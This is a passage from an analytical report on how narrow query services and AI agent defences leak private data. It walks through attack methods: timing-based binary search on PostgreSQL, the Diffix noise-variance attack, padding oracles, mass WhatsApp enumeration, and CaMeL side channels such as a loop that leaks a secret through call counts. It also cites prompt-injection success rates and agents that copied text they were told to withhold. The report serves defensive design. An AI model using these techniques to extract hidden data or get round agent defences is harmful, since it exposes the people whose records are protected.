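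Qiao and colleagues built every task to make a leak possible, so, as they acknowledge, these rates don't show how often such leaks occur in real products. Some of the leaks also involve less inference than the one in the expense report. In one printed task, the agent must check whether two records belong to the same support case. One record shows that a coded marker is present. The other contains the code's meaning, a type of network address signal, and an instruction not to copy this explanation into the note. Qwen3-32B confirmed the match and repeated the meaning, which counted as a leak, while GPT-5.4 confirmed the match without repeating it. Qwen3-32B mainly copied something it should have left out, and few people would find the fact embarrassing.

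Copying doesn't seem to explain the whole result, however. In the one-third of tasks that shared the least wording with the hidden conclusion, the models still leaked 82.3% of the time. Human reviewers checked 30% of the benchmark and agreed with the automatic scoring of completion and leaks in 90.3% of cases.

A narrow service could have helped in the support task, where the agent only needed to report whether the two records matched. A service that compared them in code could have returned "yes" without adding the explanation of the marker to the agent's context. Qiao and colleagues did not test such a service.

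### How much yes-or-no answers would change

None of the four studies tested an agent whose only tools were fixed yes-or-no services. Patil and colleagues' agents could return a whole table in one reply, such as the payment method for every employee number. The assistants that Liu and colleagues tested could write any query. Qiao and colleagues' tools returned records with labels, codes and explanatory notes. The shop therefore cannot use the leak rates to estimate how often its own agent would reveal an illness.

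Narrow services would make some of these attacks much harder. An attacker who receives whole tables can join them through a shared customer number and search for anyone with an interesting combination of details. An answer from refund_allowed contains no customer number, so it can't be joined to other data this way. A caller who may ask about any customer would still have to ask about one customer at a time, and a query budget can limit how many they ask about.

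The agent still learns what a narrow answer means from the service's name and description. It learns as much about repeat orders from a "yes" returned by is_recurring as it would from the field in the original record. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, tasks that needed only two results produced leaks 78.7% of the time. Shorter results would probably lower that rate because they contain less surplus information, but these tests don't show by how much.

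Narrow answers also don't hide the questions. Duan, Liu and colleagues studied what those questions reveal in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (October 2026). The observer in their study is a company that runs a tool server, or a gateway through which an agent's calls pass. It can't read the conversation between the user and the agent, but it keeps the calls it handles and has a language model guess the user's characteristics from them.

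Duan and colleagues invented 1,000 users with 17 characteristics each, including age, religion, income, health and email address. For every user, an agent carried out one task in each of four areas: travel, health, shopping and career learning. The agent made 67,950 calls to real tools on 25 servers. These are the percentages of characteristics that the observer's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, guessed correctly from one task:

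| What the observer sees | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No calls at all | 17.97% |
| Tool descriptions and order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, plus the results | 24.54% |
| The same, plus what the agent sent | 27.71% |
| Everything | 26.25% |

Hiding the results did not reduce the observer's success, because the agent's calls already contained places, budgets and search terms. Three other models scored between 25.29% and 28.32% with nothing hidden. An observer who could link a user's tasks across all four areas reached 32.77%. From a single task, the observer correctly guessed the user's citizenship in 57.73% of cases and religion in 50.03%. Its guesses at names, phone numbers, email addresses and government ID numbers were correct in only 35 of 16,000 attempts.

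The gain over guessing without any calls is modest, at about eight percentage points, and may be smaller for ordinary users. A language model wrote each task after reading the user's complete profile, so the tasks may contain more clues than real requests do. Duan and colleagues suggest disguising queries, sending less information in each call and keeping sessions separate, but tested none of these defences.

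When the shop runs refund_allowed itself, it learns nothing new from the call, since it already has the order. But if the agent asks a service run by the courier whether it can deliver medical supplies to a clinic on the first Monday of every month, the courier learns all three facts about Marta from the question, even if the service only answers "yes". The shop could instead give the courier a parcel number, a delivery address and a time slot. The address may still reveal the clinic, but the courier would not learn what is in the box or that the order repeats.

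## Attacks measured on working systems

The leaks in the last section came from tests with invented people, and most of the agents existed only for the tests. Researchers have also attacked software that companies run every day. Each of these systems was supposed to give restricted answers about data it kept hidden, though none was a narrow service for an AI agent.

### One question about 63 billion phone numbers

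When a new WhatsApp user lets the app read her address book, it sends the phone numbers to the company's servers and learns which ones belong to WhatsApp accounts. The servers have to answer these queries so that users can find their friends. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) queried almost every plausible mobile number in the world.

The researchers first used the numbering rules in an open-source Google library to generate 646 billion candidate phone numbers for 245 countries. Austria and Indonesia accounted for 93% of these, partly because an Austrian mobile number can have 7 to 13 digits. The researchers cut the total to 63 billion by working out which number ranges operators in those two countries actually use.

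They then used an unofficial program that contacts WhatsApp's servers directly and can check 50,000 numbers in one request. A single university server ran five sessions at a time, each checking about 7,000 numbers a second. Together the sessions checked more than 100 million numbers an hour, fast enough to finish the whole list in less than four weeks. The search found 3.5 billion accounts. The team did not disguise the search, and WhatsApp never blocked the server. By comparison, a study published in 2021 took 34 days to check 50.5 million American numbers.

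Each answer reveals only one bit, which for most people does little harm. In China, Myanmar and North Korea, which ban WhatsApp, that bit may be enough to get someone punished. Further requests returned more about each account, including a profile picture for about 57% of them. Such a list also stays useful for years. Gegenhuber and colleagues checked 488 million numbers from an earlier Facebook leak and found that about half still had active WhatsApp accounts some six years after the numbers were collected.

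The bank's budget of five questions per customer would not have stopped this search, which needed only one question per number. A service open to such a search also has to limit how many different people one caller can ask about. WhatsApp has since added such a limit. The company said a simple cap on queries would disrupt ordinary users, whose apps keep checking the same contacts. Instead, it estimates how many distinct accounts each caller has queried over the lifetime of the caller's own account, and uses the estimate to enforce the limit and to spot scrapers early. It also restricts how many public profile pictures and texts one user can fetch.

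WhatsApp's owner, Meta, was slow to respond. The researchers first reported the weak limits in September 2024, before they began the search. Meta marked a second report in March 2025 as a duplicate and closed a third in April as "not applicable", although the researchers had stated in it that the search had worked. Meetings began only after the researchers announced a publication date. By early October 2025, the researchers had retested the new limits and confirmed they worked. SBA Research's *Researchers discover security vulnerability in WhatsApp* (2025) also describes the problem as fixed. WhatsApp called the collected data "basic public information" and said it had already been developing some of the new defences.

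As with the bank's budget, an attacker can get around a per-account limit by using more accounts. If one account could check 10,000 numbers, repeating the search would take 6.3 million accounts. The shop would face the same problem on a smaller scale if it gave its agent a has_account service that accepted any email address. refund_allowed avoids this by taking the customer's identity from the login session.

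### Noise computed from the hidden records

Diffix, a commercial product from Aircloak, sits between an analyst and a database and adds noise to every count it returns. Its designers claimed that analysts could ask an unlimited number of questions, with less noise than differential privacy requires. An analyst might ask how many people in the computing department are 40 years old and do not have a high salary.

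For each condition in the question, Diffix adds two random numbers. The first, called static noise, depends only on the wording of the condition. The second, called dynamic noise, also depends on which people match the whole question. Repeating a question produces the same noise, so the analyst cannot remove it by averaging. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes the dynamic noise as a defence against difference attacks, the kind of subtraction that revealed Dodd's salary. Diffix also withholds counts for very small groups.

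*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2019) showed that the dynamic noise leaks the information it was meant to protect. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Bob has a high salary, and knows five facts that together match only Bob in the database. The attacker asks how many people without a high salary match four of the facts, then repeats the question but excludes everyone who matches the fifth. Only Bob could be in the first group but not the second.

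If Bob has a high salary, he is in neither group. Both groups then contain the same people, and most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one count from the other. If Bob does not have a high salary, the groups differ by one person, so Diffix draws new dynamic noise for the second. With five known facts, the formula for the noise gives these results:

| Bob's salary | Groups | Average difference | Typical spread (standard deviation) |
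|---|---|---|---|
| High | the same people | 0 | 1.4 |
| Not high | differ by Bob | 1 | 3.5 |

Diffix's noise hides a difference of one person well enough, but the spread of the noise shows whether that person is there. One pair of queries is seldom enough to tell, but the attacker can get more samples by excluding a different fact, or by adding redundant conditions that leave the group unchanged but make Diffix draw new noise.

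On four real data sets, Gadotti and colleagues tested a version of the attack that uses redundant conditions. It inferred a private yes-or-no attribute for at least 93% of the people, with an accuracy of 93.3% to 97.1%, and needed a median of 304 questions per person. A version that asks fewer questions targeted 55.4% of the people and was right 91.7% of the time with at most 32 questions each, so a cap of a few hundred questions would have given little protection. The attacker must already know several facts about the target that together determine the private attribute. The known facts were sufficient for 93% to 100% of the people in the four data sets.

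Gadotti and Rocher presented the work in August 2019 and reported that Aircloak planned a patch for the end of that year. The patch would make Diffix drop any condition that had very little effect on the result, including the redundant ones. The two researchers objected that this would not fix the underlying weakness and might create a new one, since Diffix would use the hidden data to decide which conditions to drop. The auditor that refused to give max(a, b) leaked a value because its decision also depended on hidden data. Diffix went through two further versions, and *Specification for Diffix Dogwood* (2021) states that the second protects against known attacks. This is the designers' own assessment, though they also set up a bounty programme for new attacks.

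A narrow service that reuses its random answers can repeat the mistake. If the developer recomputes the noise each time instead of storing it, the calculation should use a secret key, the customer's number and the question, but nothing from the record itself.

### An error that reveals an encrypted message

In 2002 Serge Vaudenay described an attack on servers that disclosed only whether an encrypted message was well formed. Many encryption methods work on blocks of a fixed size, such as 16 bytes. If a message does not fill its last block, the sender adds padding in a set pattern. In a common version, one missing byte is filled with the value 1, two missing bytes with 2 and 2, and so on. The receiving server decrypts the message, checks the padding and returns an error if it is wrong.

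In the encryption method Vaudenay studied, changing a byte in one encrypted block also changes the matching byte in the next block after decryption. The attacker can't read the decrypted byte, but he knows exactly how his change affects it. He sends altered copies of an intercepted message until the server accepts the padding. He then knows the value of the changed byte and can reverse his change to recover the original.

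A byte has 256 possible values, so finding one takes at most 256 attempts and about 128 on average. A 16-byte block takes about 2,000 attempts on average, because the server's error messages let the attacker confirm each byte separately. Without them, the attacker would have to choose among 2¹²⁸ possible blocks.

Some servers seemed safe because they encrypted their error messages. In 2003 Vaudenay and three colleagues measured how long such a server took to reply. It replied sooner when the padding was wrong because it skipped a later check. They used this difference to recover an email password in less than an hour.

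A server should therefore check that a request is genuine before doing anything that depends on the hidden content. If it first verifies a seal that the sender computed over the encrypted message, it rejects every altered copy without revealing anything about the text. Any later failure should produce the same reply after the same delay. For refund_allowed, the service should check the login session and the format of the order number before it queries the database. Even its uniform "staff" reply would leak information if the hidden content determined when the service failed, as in the retry problem described earlier.

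### Delays caused by forbidden rows

In the Supabase case, the agent's account was exempt from row-level security, the rules about who may read which rows. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, recovered hidden rows from the PostgreSQL database system while it was correctly enforcing row-level security.

The leak comes from the order in which PostgreSQL runs a search and applies an access rule. Suppose a doctor may see only her own clinic's patients and searches for a particular social security number. PostgreSQL first looks up the number in an index covering all clinics, then applies the rule to any row it finds. Checking the rule first would be slow because it would mean going through every row of the table. The doctor gets an empty result whether no patient has the number or a patient at another clinic does, but the search takes slightly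 longer in the second case because PostgreSQL has to check the rule and discard the row.

Earlier researchers had used this delay to test one value at a time, which is impractical for a social security number because nine digits allow a billion possible values. Espiritu and Cash tested ranges instead, so they could find a number by binary search. A billion is about 2³⁰, so the search needs about 30 correct observations. Each observation takes two queries, one for the range and a comparison query that is certain to match nothing.

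One wrong observation can send the search into the wrong half, so small error rates add up. If each observation is right with probability p, independently of the others, all 30 are right with probability p³⁰. Espiritu and Cash give the first two rows below as estimates. The others apply the same formula to accuracies they measured:

| Conditions | One observation correct | All 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
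| Estimate | 99.9% | 97% |
| Estimate | 99% | 74% |
| Rule looks up the doctor's clinic in a table; database at 95% load | 96.4% | 33% |
| Rule reads the clinic from the session; database idle | 72.7% | below 0.01% |
| The same, repeating each query eight times | 95.6% | 26% |

The last column is approximate because, as Espiritu and Cash note, the observations are not fully independent. The attacker can usually improve accuracy by making more queries. Four repetitions gave about 99.9% accuracy against the rule that looks up a table, even at 95% load. Distance did little to reduce accuracy. A single measurement was still right 99.76% of the time with the attacker some 3,000 kilometres away and the database otherwise idle. The rule that reads the clinic from the session leaks less because it takes less time to check, and heavy traffic hides much of what it still leaks.

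Espiritu and Cash also ran the whole search on an invented hospital database with a million patients. Acting as one doctor, their program found 99.99% of the social security numbers in two and a half hours, with 40 million queries. Testing every possible number would have taken two billion queries. When they split the work among 16 parallel processes, the search took 11 minutes but found fewer than 8% of the numbers, because the processes slowed the database and distorted one another's measurements. In a separate test on 100,000 patients, they combined conditions to match each number with the right age and postcode, and reconstructed every row.

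Espiritu and Cash found a related leak in the search systems Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, which can hide whole documents from a user. These systems rank results by a score that depends partly on how many documents contain a word, and the count includes the hidden ones. A user who can add documents can watch their scores change and work out which words other people's documents contain. Autocomplete lets her do this letter by letter. Espiritu and Cash recovered every four-word sequence from 1,000 hidden emails in six hours, though the attack was easier because nobody else was changing the collection at the time.

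For PostgreSQL, they propose two changes. The developer builds the index so that it sorts rows by clinic first, and writes the access rule in a form that lets the database use this order. The search then never touches another clinic's rows. With both changes, the attacker was right about half the time, no better than guessing. With either change alone, the attacker was still right 100% of the time. This works only for rules simple enough to express as a position in an index, and it can slow down staff who are allowed to search all clinics. A separate database for each clinic closes the leak completely but costs more to run. For the search systems, they suggest leaving hidden documents out of both the scores and the autocomplete.

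The researchers informed the three projects in January 2026, and all three acknowledged the report by 9 February. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, said it considered the problem a low priority. The paper, published in August, does not report a fix from any of them.

Their attacker could write her own queries, with ranges and combined conditions. They left open whether the attack would also work through an application that offers only a few fixed queries. refund_allowed accepts a single order number, so nobody can use it to search by range. It could still reveal whether someone else's order exists if the database finds the order first and checks the customer afterwards. The shop can use the same remedy as the clinics, an index sorted by customer and then by order number. This lets the database go straight to the logged-in customer's orders, so looking up another customer's order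 should take the same work as looking up one that doesn't exist.

### Permitted calls that reveal a secret

CaMeL, the two-model agent defence in which Garby and colleagues found a leak through retries, has other side channels. Its developers, Debenedetti and colleagues, demonstrated them when they published the system in 2025. In its normal mode, CaMeL tracks which data went into a value, but not which data determined whether or how often a call was made.

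Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, illustrate the problem with a loop:

```
for i in range(secret):
    fetch("ping")
```

Every call passes the check because the word "ping" is not confidential. But if the secret is 7, the receiving web server logs seven calls. A simple condition has the same effect on a smaller scale, as when the coat's manufacturer learned of an injury from the fixed warning.

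Exceptions, which are errors that stop a program, leak information in a similar way. Suppose the program fails whenever a confidential field is empty, and its next step would have fetched a public page. An attacker who can see visits to that page learns from the missing visit that the field was empty, without needing to see the error message. Each run reveals one bit.

Like LLMbda, CaMeL's strict mode labels everything inside a loop or branch according to the data that controlled it, so the policy can block the calls in the example. Tallam and Miller propose switching this mode on automatically when a loop depends on a secret, and then blocking calls that change anything or asking the user to confirm them. They also suggest capping the number of repetitions or combining all the calls into one. A cap only reduces the leak. With at most ten repetitions, the server can still see eleven different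 counts, or about 3.5 bits.

They recommend handling exceptions by having a failed step return an ordinary value marked as an error, so that the program continues through the same steps as after a success. They recommend handling delays by making every sensitive operation take as long as the slowest one. If a lookup usually takes 0.2 seconds but occasionally takes 5, every customer would wait 5 seconds. Requests for confirmation also have a drawback, because people who see too many of them begin to approve them without reading.

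Tallam and Miller did not test these measures against side channels, so it is not known how well they work or how much they hinder the agent. The published figures cover CaMeL as a whole. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The best available indication of how much a strict mode might reduce task completion comes from SPA, whose similar rule for untrusted data nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven defences that work outside the model and identified side channels as one of the problems these defences handle worst.

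### The same searches through an agent

In the attacks on WhatsApp, Diffix and PostgreSQL, a program written by researchers sent the questions straight to the system. An attacker who has to go through a chat agent is much slower. Suppose the agent needs two seconds for each answer and passes on one question at a time:

| Goal | Questions | Time at two seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| One private attribute of one person in Diffix | up to 32 | 1 minute |
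| One social security number, from delays | about 60 | 2 minutes |
| One encrypted block of 16 bytes | about 2,000 | just over an hour |
| A million social security numbers | 40 million | 2.6 years |
| Every number on the WhatsApp list | 63 billion | 4,000 years |

The agent's slowness protects the population as a whole, but it hardly protects one person targeted by an attacker. It also protects less if the attacker can run many conversations at once. With 1,200, the WhatsApp search would take a little over three years.

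Delays are probably harder to exploit through a chat window than the table suggests, because a language model's response time varies by far more than the time PostgreSQL needs to check an access rule. Espiritu and Cash connected directly to the database and did not test how intermediate systems would affect their measurements. However, an agent that can run code next to the service could time the calls itself. Nobody seems to have published a test of either route.

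The model's refusals cannot reliably replace limits in the service, because an attacker can keep trying. In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, attacks using instructions planted in coding tasks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues also note that most defences outside the model have been tested only against fixed sets of attacks. When other researchers let attackers adapt to twelve defences that work by training or filtering the model, most failed more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules. The attack success rate did not rise, but they used only one small model and one attack template.

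Field measurements of narrow services behind agents are even scarcer. WhatsApp's case became public because outsiders could reach the service and spent months pressing the company to act. Outsiders can reach a shop's refund_allowed only through the shop's agent, and the shop has little reason to publish what people extract from it. A useful field test would give attackers ordinary customer accounts and a fixed number of conversations. It would count how many facts about other customers they obtained from the answers, errors and delays, and how many honest customers the query limits blocked.
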